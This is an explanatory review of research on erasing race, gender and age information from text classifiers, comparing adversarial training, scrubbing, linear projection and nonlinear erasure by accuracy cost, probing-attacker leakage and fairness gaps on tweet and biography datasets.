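# The accuracy cost of removing demographic information from text classifiers

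## What is measured: accuracy, leakage and fairness

A text classifier is a program that sorts writing into categories, such as tweets into happy or sad, or online biographies into those of nurses or surgeons. As it learns from labelled examples, it also picks up information it isn't trained to predict, such as the race, gender or age of the people behind the text. Researchers have developed various methods for suppressing this information. These methods usually make the classifier somewhat less accurate, and published estimates of the loss range from zero to more than fifteen percentage points. The estimates differ partly because experimenters measured different things and compared their results with different baselines.

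### Encoder, classifier and attacker

Nearly all the experiments share a design that *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) set out for tweets. Each text x has two labels. Y is the label for the main task, such as sentiment or occupation, and Z is the protected attribute, a demographic property that should play no part in predicting Y. An encoder h turns the text into a representation, a vector that typically holds some hundreds of numbers, and a smaller classifier c predicts Y from that vector alone. The prediction is c(h(x)), so c can use information about the author only if h(x) contains it.

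After training, the experimenter freezes the encoder, runs the texts through it and trains a new classifier, the attacker, to predict Z from the resulting vectors alone. If the attacker does better than guessing on held-out examples, the vectors contain information about Z.

Erasure means changing a representation so that this attack fails. Adversarial training does this by training the encoder against a built-in adversary, while linear projection leaves the encoder unchanged and removes the directions that reveal Z from its vectors. In both cases the attack comes after erasure, because an encoder trained against one adversary may still be vulnerable to another.

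Deleting the words that explicitly mark a person's gender can leave other clues to it in the text. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) give the made-up example of Nancy Lee, a nurse with years of experience in patient support. Deleting "Nancy" and "she" removes every explicit mark of gender, but patient support suggests nursing and most nurses are women, so a classifier can still guess her gender. From real biographies, they deleted first names, gendered pronouns and titles such as "Mrs", but kept words like "husband" and "mother". They compare the procedure to an orchestra audition behind a curtain, where the jury can still hear the candidate's shoes. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) call ways of predicting a protected attribute from other features "redundant encodings". In a tweet, the redundant feature may be just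 a spelling.

The nurse's biography also shows why erasing gender information can reduce accuracy. The words that indicate her gender are largely the same words that indicate her occupation, so a method that weakens the gender signal is likely to weaken the occupation signal too.

### Leakage, chance and cost

Leakage is the attacker's accuracy compared with the chance level, which is the accuracy of always guessing the most common value of Z. The chance level is 50% when two groups are equally large and higher when they are not. For example, in the German customer reviews used in *Privacy-preserving Neural Representations of Text* (Coavoux, Narayan and Cohen, 2018), 75.2% of the reviewers are of one gender. An attacker with 75% accuracy on these reviews does no better than chance, but the same accuracy on a balanced collection would be a serious leak.

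An attribute is guarded against a given kind of attacker when no attacker of that kind can predict it better than chance. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) call an attribute Z guarded against a class of classifiers if none of them predicts it better than guessing the majority value. Much of their work concerns linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector with a threshold and so divide the space with a flat surface. If the vectors of one group lie close to a central point and those of the other form a ring around it, a linear classifier separates the groups poorly, but a small neural network can learn to tell them apart by their distance from the centre. Nonlinear erasure therefore has a stricter aim, which Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) describe in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* as making it impossible for a nonlinear predictor to recover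 the attribute.

Nobody can test every possible classifier, so no experiment can show that Z is guarded against all of them. A weak attacker makes an erasure method look more effective than it is, and Coavoux and colleagues concede that one attacker's failure is not enough evidence that a representation is safe. Similarly, Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, treat their own leakage figures as lower bounds because a better attacker may be available.

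The accuracy cost, which is weighed against leakage, is main-task accuracy before the intervention minus main-task accuracy after it, in percentage points. If a classifier's accuracy falls from 80% to 77%, the cost is three points. The cost is negative if the intervention improves accuracy.

Most methods can be applied at different strengths, so a single pair of numbers for cost and leakage reflects only one choice of strength. A trade-off curve shows the range by plotting main-task accuracy against leakage, or against some measure of unfairness, as the intervention grows stronger. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) produce such a curve by erasing gradually. After each round, they record the main-task accuracy and the highest score that any of several nonlinear attackers achieves. They continue until that score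 is close to chance level, which they place at the origin of the plot. Curves like these let readers compare two methods at the same leakage, rather than a weak setting of one with a strong setting of the other.

### Fairness of the predictions

Leakage is a property of the vector, whereas the usual fairness criteria concern only how the predicted label Ŷ relates to Y and Z.

Demographic parity requires that each group receive each prediction at the same rate:

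P(Ŷ = y | Z = 0) = P(Ŷ = y | Z = 1)

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) presents demographic parity as a stronger form of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's "four-fifths rule". That rule requires the selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group to be at least 80% of the rate for the most-selected group. Hardt and colleagues object that a lender could satisfy parity by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, provided the percentages match. They also object that parity rules out even a perfect predictor when the true label (Y) is correlated with the demographic attribute (Z).

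Demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates across groups, limits accuracy when the groups' true rates differ. Suppose that 90% of one group and 70% of an equally large second group would repay a loan. If the lender approves both groups at the same rate r, the error rates are at least |0.9 − r| and |0.7 − r|, which sum to at least 0.2. At least 10% of all decisions must therefore be wrong, however good the data. A dataset's skew is the degree to which the demographic attribute Z and the label Y go together, and under demographic parity the best attainable accuracy falls as skew rises. Some of the accuracy loss in a skewed dataset therefore comes from the criterion itself, and no method that satisfies the criterion can avoid it.

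Hardt and colleagues proposed equal opportunity instead. People who truly belong to a class should have the same chance of being recognised as members of it, whichever group they come from. (Their stricter version, equalized odds, demands equal rates of false positives as well.) A perfect predictor passes both. The corresponding measure is the TPR gap, where TPR stands for true positive rate, the share of true members of a class whom the classifier recognises:

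TPR(z, y) = P(Ŷ = y | Z = z, Y = y)

Gap(z, y) = TPR(z, y) − TPR(z′, y)

Here z and z′ are the two values of the protected attribute. If a classifier recognised 75% of male surgeons and 50% of female surgeons, the gap for women in surgery would be −0.25. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that a recruiter who relied on such a classifier would deepen an existing gender imbalance. If women make up 20% of surgeons, at these rates they make up only about 14% of the surgeons the classifier correctly identifies.

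With many classes there are many gaps, and experimenters usually condense them into a root mean square over the set of classes C:

Gap(RMS) = √[ (1/|C|) × Σ Gap(z, y)² ]

The sum runs over all classes y in C. In *What's in a Name?*, Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019) chose squaring over a plain average because it gives more influence to large gaps, which they most wanted to reduce. For example, gaps of 0.02 and 0.20 have a mean of 0.11 but a root mean square of about 0.14. Squaring also keeps a gap that favours men in one occupation from cancelling a gap that favours women in another.

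### The two main datasets

Much of the evidence comes from two collections of text. The older is a Twitter corpus from *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, 2016), which contains 59.2 million tweets sent in 2013 by 2.8 million users in the United States. Twitter does not record race, so Blodgett and colleagues looked up the census area each message came from, typically a neighbourhood of 600 to 3,000 people, and averaged the racial composition of these areas for each user. They then fitted a statistical model in which each of four demographic categories has a characteristic vocabulary and one author's language can vary from message to message. Words that the model associates with African-American neighbourhoods include "iont" for "I don't" and "talmbout" for "talking about".

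Elazar and Goldberg turned this corpus into a classification task. They kept tweets for which the model's confidence exceeded 80%, and treated African-American English and Standard American English as stand-ins for Black and white authors. They labeled sentiment by whether a tweet contained happy or sad emojis, discarded tweets with both, and deleted the emojis from the text. Another main task on the same corpus is predicting whether a tweet mentioned another user. Their training set has 166,000 tweets and is balanced on both labels, so chance accuracy is 50%. Later experimenters often unbalance it to study skew.

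The race and sentiment labels only approximate what they are named for. Blodgett and colleagues call their neighbourhood figures a "rough proxy" for the author's demographics, and stress that not all African-Americans speak the dialect and not all its speakers are African-American. Saillenfest and Lemberger describe the "race" label simply as the linguistic style of the tweet. Since the tweet's words helped to determine this label, the text predicts it unusually well, and Elazar and Goldberg regard the data as an extreme case. A method that removes this information is mostly removing dialect, and it is hard to say how far the result would carry over to self-reported race. The users are also not a representative sample of the country. According to *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017), African-American, Hispanic and younger people were markedly over-represented in Twitter's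 early years. The sentiment label is noisy too. For example, the tweet "You make me so angry, yet you make me so happy" counts as negative, and misclassifying it is not the fault of the method.

The other collection is Bias in Bios. De-Arteaga and colleagues searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines in which a name precedes a phrase such as "is a nurse", and gathered 397,340 English biographies in 28 occupations. The occupation label comes from each biography's opening sentence, and the classifier has to predict it from the rest of the text. The gender label comes from the pronouns. Later copies differ by a few thousand biographies. Ravfogel and colleagues, for example, had 393,423 because some pages had gone offline.

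Pronouns are better evidence of gender than a postcode is of race, although De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that a binary label fails to represent people who do not fit it. They cannot be sure that the subjects wrote their own biographies, so the gendered style may be somebody else's, and people with online biographies are not typical of the workforce. The occupations also differ greatly in size, with professors accounting for 118,400 of the biographies, nearly 30%, and rappers for 1,406. A method that made a classifier much worse at recognising rappers would barely change overall accuracy, but the root mean square of the TPR gaps gives both occupations equal weight.

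### What a fall in leakage is for

Experimenters reduce leakage for different reasons, and the same figure can be good news for one purpose and beside the point for another.

One purpose of removing demographic information is privacy. *Towards Robust and Privacy-preserving Text Representations* (2018) starts from the premise that texts convey information about their authors, often inadvertently, that many would rather keep private. Coavoux and colleagues imagine a phone that computes a representation of a text and sends it to a model in the cloud, while an eavesdropper intercepts it. In this setting leakage is itself the harm, so the attacker used to measure it should be as strong as the experimenter can make it. A representation guarded only against linear classifiers offers little protection, since an eavesdropper can use a neural network.

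Another purpose is to make decisions that ignore the attribute. Elazar and Goldberg have hiring, credit and insurance in mind, and Romanov and colleagues remark that a mention of softball in a biography is not a good reason to think its subject is less likely to be a software engineer. If the representation contains no information about Z, the decision cannot depend on Z. But a decision can also ignore Z when the representation does contain information about it, because the final classifier may not use that information. It can also be enough to guard Z against the kind of classifier that makes the decision. When the last layer is linear, as in the work of Ravfogel and colleagues, linear guarding is the relevant standard.

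Guarding a demographic attribute does not guarantee equal error rates across groups. Elazar and Goldberg argue in an appendix that, on balanced data, it guarantees demographic parity, equalized odds and equal opportunity. They are right about parity, provided the attribute is guarded against every classifier, but the other two do not follow. For example, a representation could consist of a single digit, 0 or 1, that always matches the true sentiment for one group and is random for the other. On balanced data, half the digits are 1 in each group, so no attacker can tell the groups apart. But a classifier that reads off the digit recognises every happy tweet from the first group and only half of those from the second. Ravfogel and colleagues say that obliviousness to Z does not in general amount to equalized odds or equal opportunity. Both would follow if Z were guarded separately within each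 class of Y, such as among the happy tweets alone or the nurses alone, but this is a stronger requirement than low leakage over the whole dataset. Equal opportunity does not require low leakage either, because a classifier that makes no mistakes has a TPR gap of zero, however much its representation reveals.

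## Adversarial training on tweets: suppressing author race, gender and age

The tweets that Elazar and Goldberg prepared give adversarial training favourable conditions. Each dataset has equal numbers of tweets with each main-task label, and each demographic group wrote half of the tweets under each label. Race is therefore statistically independent of sentiment, so a perfect sentiment classifier would satisfy demographic parity. If suppressing race makes a classifier less accurate on these data, the loss must come from the training procedure or from words that carry information about both race and sentiment, not from the fairness criterion.

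The race labels come from the dialect corpus. For gender and age, Elazar and Goldberg took 160,000 training tweets from a collection made for PAN16, a 2016 contest in author profiling. The collection covers 436 Twitter users. Annotators judged the users' gender from names and photographs and worked out their age from LinkedIn profiles. The age groups are 18–34 and 35 or over. The main task on this collection is mention prediction.

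The encoder is an LSTM, a network that reads a tweet word by word, updating a vector of 300 numbers. When trained directly on the demographic labels, it predicted race with 83.9% accuracy, gender with 67.7% and age with 64.8%. When it was trained only on sentiment, an attacker could still recover race from its vectors 64.5% of the time.

### Gradient reversal

Adversarial training adds a second classifier, the adversary, which learns to predict Z from h(x) while the encoder is still learning. The two sides minimise different quantities:

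adversary: L(adv(h(x)), z)

encoder and main classifier: L(c(h(x)), y) − L(adv(h(x)), z)

L is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when a classifier gives the correct label a high probability. Because of the minus sign, the encoder is trained to produce vectors that make the adversary's predictions worse.

In practice Elazar and Goldberg use a gradient-reversal layer, a device from Ganin and Lempitsky's 2015 work on adapting classifiers to new domains. A neural network learns by computing gradients, which show how the loss would change if each internal weight changed slightly, and then shifting the weights to reduce the loss. This computation runs backwards, from the output towards the input. The gradient-reversal layer sits between the encoder and the adversary. On the way forward it passes h(x) on unchanged, and on the way back it multiplies the gradient by −λ. The adversary therefore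 learns in the ordinary way, while the encoder receives the adversary's gradient with its sign flipped:

change in encoder weights = −η × (∂L_Y/∂θ − λ × ∂L_Z/∂θ)

θ denotes the encoder's parameters, η is the step size, and L_Y and L_Z are the losses on the main task and the protected attribute. At λ = 0, the adversary has no effect on the encoder. As λ grows, training puts more weight on hiding Z and less on predicting Y. The default λ is 1.

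The two terms conflict because both depend on the same vector from the encoder. The sentiment and race labels are unrelated in these data, but a classifier has to predict both from the same words. An encoder that reduces the differences between two dialects may also reduce the differences in how their speakers express pleasure or annoyance.

### Results on balanced data

The table compares encoders trained without and with an adversary. All figures are percentages, and chance is 50% in every column.

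| Main task | Protected attribute | Main-task accuracy, before | Main-task accuracy, after | Attacker, before | Attacker, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 67.4 | 64.7 | 64.5 | 56.0 |
| Mention | Race | 81.2 | 81.5 | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Mention | Gender | 77.5 | 75.6 | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Mention | Age | 74.7 | 72.5 | 59.4 | 57.3 |

Adversarial training lowered sentiment accuracy by 2.7 points in one race experiment and mention-prediction accuracy by about two points in the gender and age experiments. In the other race experiment, mention-prediction accuracy rose by 0.3 points, too small a gain to be meaningful on a test set of 10,000 tweets. Race leakage fell by about eight and a half points in both race experiments, even though accuracy fell in only one. Much more leakage remained in the mention encoder than in the sentiment encoder, however, and the attacker still recovered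 race from it 63.1% of the time. For gender and age, the adversary removed little of the leakage, and accuracy fell by about as many points as leakage did.

### The training adversary and the later attacker

After 50 training passes through the sentiment data, the adversary predicted race with 49.0% accuracy, no better than chance. But when Elazar and Goldberg froze the encoder and trained an attacker with the same architecture on the same tweets, it predicted race with 56.0% accuracy. In the other three experiments, the adversary finished within four points of 50%, while the attacker scored between 57.3% and 63.1%.

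The difference arises because the adversary trains on vectors that keep changing, while the attacker trains on a fixed set for as long as it needs. Each change to the vectors makes that particular adversary less accurate, so its low accuracy shows that the encoder has moved the information to where the current adversary does not find it.

Reusing the same tweets lowered the attacker's accuracy, because the encoder had learned to remove race from those tweets. When Elazar and Goldberg repeated the attack with 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, the attacker's accuracy rose to 59.7%. This test is more realistic, since a deployed classifier mostly processes new text.

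A trade-off based on the adversary's own accuracy therefore overstates how much demographic information was removed, although the loss of accuracy it reports may be correct. On the sentiment task, it would suggest that race was completely removed for a loss of 2.7 points of accuracy, when a new attacker could still recover race well above chance.

Elazar and Goldberg make this criticism of *Towards Robust and Privacy-preserving Text Representations*, which predicts the star ratings of customer reviews while hiding the reviewer's sex, age and location. Protecting all three at once left the rating score (an F1 score, which combines precision and recall) practically unchanged, at 40.2 compared with 40.1 without protection. Accuracy at predicting sex fell from 66.9% to 62.5%, almost exactly the 62.3% that always guessing the same sex would achieve. But these accuracies come from applying the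 training adversaries to test reviews and were not checked with a new attacker, so it is unknown how much the vectors still revealed about sex.

### Where the remaining information sits

The encoder failed to hide race even in the tweets it had trained on, so overfitting to those tweets does not fully explain why attackers could recover it. Elazar and Goldberg trained attackers on 90% of the training tweets and tested them on the remaining 10%. The attackers scored between 58.1% and 64.3%, whereas perfect hiding would have kept them at 50%.

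They then tested which part of the encoder caused the leak, the table that gives each word its own vector or the recurrent network that combines those vectors. They swapped these parts between an unprotected encoder, trained without an adversary, and a protected one, trained with five. The attacker's accuracy was 59.3% with the protected network and unprotected word vectors. It was 67.8% with the unprotected network and protected word vectors, higher than with the fully unprotected encoder. Most of the leakage therefore comes from how the network combines words.

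Word vectors still contribute, and rare words seem to be part of the reason. Elazar and Goldberg trained ten protected encoders from different random starting points and picked out the tweets whose race label at least nine of the ten attackers predicted correctly. These included "Naw im cool" and "Been doing Spanish homework for 2 hours". The words in these tweets were rarer in the training data than those in tweets on which the attackers split evenly. A rare word's vector gets few updates during training, so the adversary can change it only a few times.

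### Stronger adversaries

Strengthening the adversary may help if it is too weak. Elazar and Goldberg varied its size, its weight λ and the number of adversaries. If main-task accuracy and leakage traded off smoothly, each increase in the adversary's strength would lower both. The table gives main-task accuracy, then the attacker's accuracy, for the changes in λ and the number of adversaries.

| Setting | Sentiment / race | Mention / gender | Mention / age |
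|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 67.4 / 64.5 | 77.5 / 60.1 | 74.7 / 59.4 |
| λ = 0.5 | 63.9 / 56.8 | 75.6 / 57.8 | 73.1 / 54.8 |
| λ = 1 (default) | 64.7 / 56.0 | 75.6 / 58.5 | 72.5 / 57.3 |
| λ = 1.5 | 64.9 / 57.4 | 75.6 / 54.9 | 72.5 / 56.8 |
| λ = 2 | 64.2 / 57.3 | 76.0 / 42.8 | 72.1 / 58.5 |
| λ = 3 | 65.8 / 60.2 | 73.7 / 56.4 | 72.5 / 43.7 |
| λ = 5 | 50.0 / – | 73.6 / 56.5 | 69.0 / 53.2 |
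| 2 adversaries | 62.4 / 57.4 | 74.8 / 56.4 | 72.8 / 58.8 |
| 3 adversaries | 66.5 / 56.5 | 75.3 / 54.9 | 72.1 / 56.7 |
| 5 adversaries | 63.8 / 54.8 | 74.3 / 54.1 | 70.1 / 55.7 |

Two of the attackers scored well below 50%. Because there are only two groups, reversing every answer from an attacker with 42.8% accuracy would give 57.2% accuracy, so the two scores indicate the same amount of leakage.

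Raising λ from 1 to 3 on the sentiment task increased both sentiment accuracy and race leakage, although a higher λ should lower both. At λ = 5 the encoder stopped learning the main task, and sentiment accuracy fell to 50%. For age, the weakest setting (λ = 0.5) gave higher mention accuracy and less leakage than the default. Age followed the expected pattern only at λ = 5, where the attacker's accuracy fell to 53.2% and mention accuracy fell by 5.7 points.

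Elazar and Goldberg also tried adversaries with 500 to 8,000 hidden units instead of the default 300, but larger adversaries did not consistently remove more demographic information. On the sentiment task, every larger adversary left slightly more race information than the default. For gender, the largest reduced the attacker's accuracy to 55.4% with the same main-task accuracy as the default. For age, the attacker's accuracy was 60.2% with a 5,000-unit adversary, higher than with no adversary.

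Several adversaries, each with its own random starting point, may each find a different trace of the attribute, but nothing in the loss makes them differ. Later methods set out to correct this weakness. Five adversaries gave the lowest race leakage of any setting, 54.8%, but reduced sentiment accuracy by 3.6 points. They were also the best option when race and sentiment were correlated. However, they made training less stable. Main-task accuracy stayed at chance for the first five passes through the data, and with ten adversaries the model could not learn the main task. Elazar and Goldberg also tried deeper adversaries, restarting the adversary at intervals, and combining the changes, but none of these improved the results further.

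These results make it hard to give a single figure for how much accuracy a sentiment classifier loses when race is hidden from it. With three adversaries, the attacker's accuracy fell to 56.5% and the classifier lost 0.9 points, while with one adversary the attacker's accuracy fell to 56.0% and the classifier lost 2.7 points. Elazar and Goldberg give one figure per setting and no measure of spread, so some of the irregularity may be due to chance in training, which would also affect anyone who tried only one setting.

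### A second look at gender and age

Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, including Elazar, re-examined the gender and age results in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019). They asked whether the attackers had learned anything general about how men and women, or younger and older people, write. An attacker may rely on phrases such as "as a mother", which indicate gender in almost any text, but it may also rely on coincidences in one collection of tweets, which are likely with only 436 users.

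Barrett and colleagues reran the 2018 code and set aside 10,000 tweets by authors who did not appear in the training data. Attackers against the adversarially trained encoders reached 53.7% accuracy for gender and 53.5% for age on those tweets, lower than in 2018 but still significantly above chance. They then applied the same attackers to other datasets. Accuracy for gender was 52.6% on tweets by 100 new authors, 50.7% on another Twitter dataset, and 50% or less on blogs, hotel reviews and other social media. Accuracy for age was close to 50% on reviews and social media, but 55.1% on blogs.

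Attackers did no better against the encoders trained *without* an adversary. The age attacker scored 67.9% on the held-out PAN16 tweets but at most 51.0% on any other collection. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the leakage consisted largely of patterns specific to one sample, which would not bias the model's decisions on new text. Human readers also found few clues to gender. The researchers showed 28 volunteers the tweets for which the attackers had predicted the author's gender most confidently, and the volunteers' ratings did not differ significantly between male and female authors.

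This weakens the 2018 results for gender and age, but Barrett and colleagues trained every attacker on PAN16 tweets and then applied it to the other collections. Nobody tested how well an eavesdropper could do by training a new attacker on labelled examples from those collections. Barrett and colleagues also did not re-examine race. The 59.7% result for race came from new tweets, but from the same corpus. The labels in that corpus depend partly on dialect words, which are less likely to be coincidences of one sample. Barrett and colleagues object to measuring leakage within a single sample, and they say their results do not show whether adversarial training is a good or a poor method.

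### Adversarial Scrubbing

Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification*, changed both the architecture and the encoder's training objective. Their encoder is BERT, a language model already trained on a large body of text. They place a Scrubber, a small two-layer network, between BERT and the classifiers. The Scrubber turns BERT's vector into a new vector u, and the main classifier and the adversary both receive only u.

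Gradient reversal rewards the encoder when the adversary is wrong. Adversarial Scrubbing mainly rewards it when the adversary is uncertain. If d(u) is the adversary's list of probabilities for the groups, the encoder, Scrubber and main classifier together minimise

L(c(u), y) − λ₁ H(d(u)) + λ₂ δ(d(u))

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For two groups, it peaks at one bit when the adversary gives each a probability of 50%, and it drops to 0.47 bits when the probabilities are 90% and 10%. The δ term is roughly the probability that the adversary gives to the correct group. Training alternates between improving the adversary on its own task and updating the other three parts with this loss.

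The δ term was unsuitable for binary attributes because the Scrubber learned to make the adversary choose the opposite group, which kept δ low but preserved the information in reversed form. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues therefore set λ₂ to zero in all the tweet experiments and used entropy alone.

They also prove that, under certain conditions, the trained vectors do not leak the protected attribute. One condition is that the adversary can predict the attribute as well as the vectors allow. The 2018 experiments suggest that adversaries in practice are much weaker than that.

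### Description length

An attacker's final accuracy doesn't measure how hard the information was to extract. One attacker might reach 60% after a hundred examples, while another needs a hundred thousand. To capture this difference, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues used description-length probing, which Voita and Titov introduced in 2020.

The technique treats prediction as a problem of sending messages. Alice and Bob both hold the vectors, but only Alice knows the protected labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. A label to which their shared classifier gives a probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so a confident correct prediction at 90% costs 0.15 bits, a coin toss costs one bit, and a label that the classifier thought only 10% likely costs 3.3 bits. Alice sends the labels in blocks. After each block, Bob trains a new classifier on everything received so far,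 and Alice uses it to encode the next block. The total is

t₁ log₂ C − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i+1 | vectors in block i+1)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, C is the number of possible labels and pᵢ is the classifier trained on the first i blocks. If the vectors reveal the attribute clearly, Bob's early classifiers are already good and the total is short. After erasure the description should be longer for the protected attribute, but it should stay short for the main task.

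In the next table, "before" means BERT trained on the main task without an adversary. The attacker columns show percentage points above 50%, and description length is for the protected attribute.

| Main task, protected attribute | Main-task accuracy, before | After | Attacker above 50%, before | After | Description length, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 76.4 | 72.9 | 31.2 | 8.2 | 176.2 | 290.6 |
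| Mention, gender | 89.7 | 89.8 | 18.5 | 0.8 | 267.6 | 313.9 |
| Mention, age | 89.3 | 89.2 | 10.1 | 4.7 | 295.4 | 315.1 |

BERT did far better than the LSTM on both main tasks, but it also leaked more information about the authors. Scrubbing lowered BERT's sentiment accuracy by 3.5 points, close to the 3.6 points the LSTM lost with five adversaries, and removed much more leakage because there was more to remove. It barely lowered accuracy on mention prediction.

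The Scrubber protects the vector it computes, u, but not the BERT vector it computes u from. An attacker scored 58.2 for race on u and 69.7 on the BERT vector. Sending the BERT vector from a phone to a server would therefore reveal much of what scrubbing was meant to hide.

Protecting one attribute does not fully protect another. When Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues removed only age information from the PAN16 tweets, the attacker's F1 score for gender fell from 69.3 to 62.6. When they used one adversary for each attribute, the attacker's score fell to 54.4 for gender and 53.8 for age, and mention prediction stayed at 88.6.

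The description lengths need some caution because Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues computed them on the same tweets they had used to train the model to remove race. The sentiment results show that this can be misleading. Scrubbing shortened the description of sentiment from 99.0 to 56.9, as if sentiment had become easier to predict, but the F1 score for sentiment fell from 76.9 to 72.9. If the lengths are in thousands of bits, the race total of 290.6 for about 166,000 binary labels comes to 1.75 bits per label, whereas sending the labels without a classifier would take one bit each. The classifiers must have made many confident mistakes, so the total reflects how poorly they were calibrated as well as how much race information the vectors contained.

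### What later attackers recovered

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues took 50% as the chance level for race, but in the sentiment data it appears to be about 63%. Akbari and colleagues found that 63.07% of these tweets are in Standard American English. In a follow-up study, *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization*, two of the original team, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2022), measured the same results against a majority baseline, and the differences they report imply a baseline of about 63.4%. The race attacker was therefore about 18 points above chance before scrubbing, not 31. After scrubbing, it scored 58.2%, which is lower than it would have scored by always guessing the majority group. That could mean scrubbing removed race entirely, or that the attacker was poorly trained.

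The same follow-up tested Adversarial Scrubbing on race and mention prediction, a pair that the 2021 experiments had left out. Mention prediction lost only 0.6 points, but the attacker for race was still 21.7 points above the baseline, down from 28.7 before scrubbing. Much as with the LSTM, the small loss on the task came with a small reduction in leakage. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi also introduced FaRM, which adds a penalty to the training loss to make the vectors of different groups overlap. It brought the attacker for race to within 0.3 points of the baseline on both tasks, but mention prediction lost 2.9 points and sentiment lost 3.7.

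All of these figures come from one kind of attacker, a small neural network with the default settings of a standard software library. Akbari and colleagues used ten attackers and kept the best score. They used three neural networks and seven support vector machines, which are classifiers that can draw curved boundaries between groups. They compared five earlier methods, including Adversarial Scrubbing and FaRM. Even after the most thorough of the five, an attacker could predict race with accuracy 12 points above chance on the mention task and 13 points above chance on sentiment. On the sentiment data, the attacker's accuracy was about 76%, compared with 58.2% for the earlier attacker after scrubbing.

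Another of their tests, on biographies, shows that a weak attacker can make information seem erased when it isn't. After one attempt at erasing gender, their neural networks predicted it no better than chance, but a support vector machine reached about 80%. When the researchers compressed the vectors into fewer dimensions and retrained the neural networks, the networks did about as well as the support vector machine.

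## Skewed data: when author race predicts the label

In the balanced tweets, race and sentiment are unrelated, so guessing an author's race doesn't make a classifier more accurate. In other data, guessing a demographic trait can help. Elazar and Goldberg give the example of CVs used to predict who would suit a management job, where women are rare among the managers but common among everyone else. A classifier trained on these CVs can raise its accuracy by favouring men, and a method that hides gender removes that gain.

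To imitate this situation, experimenters keep the tweets half happy and half sad, and half in each dialect, but change how the halves overlap. At 80% skew, 80% of the happy tweets are in African-American English and 80% of the sad ones are in Standard American English. Out of every 100 tweets:

| | African-American English | Standard American English |
|---|---|---|
| Happy | 40 | 10 |
| Sad | 10 | 40 |

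At 50% skew, each cell holds 25 tweets and the data are balanced.

At 80% skew, knowing only the dialect is enough to guess the sentiment label with 80% accuracy. A classifier has to infer the dialect from the words, but this is easy, since the LSTM trained directly on race was right 83.9% of the time. If its mistakes fall evenly on happy and sad tweets, converting its race predictions into sentiment predictions would give about 70% accuracy (0.839 × 0.8 + 0.161 × 0.2). The same network reached only 67.4% when predicting sentiment on balanced tweets, so dialect is the better clue in the skewed data.

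### What three methods lost

Without an adversary, skewing the data raised the LSTM's sentiment accuracy from 67.4% to 79.5% and the attacker's accuracy on race from 64.5% to 73.5%. Mention prediction accuracy changed less, rising by 4.8 points when race was skewed and 2.8 points when age was skewed, and falling by 0.7 points when gender was skewed. Tweets reveal gender and age less clearly than race, so the model is less able to use them to predict the label.

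Adversarial training then lowered sentiment accuracy from 79.5% to 76.8% and race leakage from 23.5 to 10.6 points above chance. Accuracy fell by the same 2.7 points on balanced tweets, where there was less race information to remove. But an LSTM that ignored dialect should score about 67%, as it did on balanced tweets. If the test tweets were skewed like the training tweets, the classifier was still using dialect to predict sentiment, and its accuracy fell only slightly because adversarial training removed only part of that reliance.

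Stronger adversaries did not improve the tradeoff between leakage and accuracy. Using five adversaries cut leakage to 8.6 points above chance but lowered sentiment accuracy by eight points, to 71.5%. At the highest adversary weight, the classifier stopped learning sentiment. Every other setting that Elazar and Goldberg tried gave lower accuracy and more leakage than the default.

Ravfogel and colleagues varied the skew from 50% to 80%, using 50,000 tweets for each sentiment and each race. They started from DeepMoji, an encoder trained on more than a billion tweets to predict which emoji belongs to a text. Its vectors contain a lot of information about dialect, and Elazar and Goldberg's attacker recovered race from them with 84.7% accuracy. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a small sentiment network on top of DeepMoji, used linear projection to remove the directions that reveal race from the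 network's hidden layer, and retrained the last layer.

Akbari and colleagues repeated the design with DeepMoji, using a version of their nonlinear method, Obliviator, that does not use the sentiment labels during erasure. The last column of the table gives sentiment accuracy when their attackers predict race with 55% accuracy.

| Skew | Accuracy before projection | After | TPR gap before projection | After | Accuracy before Obliviator | After, with race at 55% |
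|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76 | 75 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 75.4 | 74.5 |
| 60% | 78 | 74 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 75.6 | 69.6 |
| 70% | 81 | 66 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 74.2 | 62.8 |
| 80% | 84 | 67 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 72.4 | 57.8 |

Both methods cost about one point without skew. At 80% skew, projection cost 17 points and Obliviator 14.6.

These accuracy losses depend heavily on when the experimenter stops removing information. Ravfogel and colleagues call their number of projection rounds "somehow arbitrary". At 80% skew, the first 180 rounds greatly reduced the TPR gap with little loss of accuracy, but accuracy fell faster after that. Obliviator follows a similar pattern. At the same skew, sentiment accuracy was 70.4% when attackers could still predict race 75% of the time, 64.1% when they could do so 65% of the time, and 57.8% at 55%. Without skew, sentiment accuracy fell by less than a point over the whole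 decline in attackers' accuracy.

### The limit set by base rates

Demographic parity makes some loss of accuracy unavoidable when base rates differ, as in the lender example. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proved the general limit for any classifier with two possible outputs.

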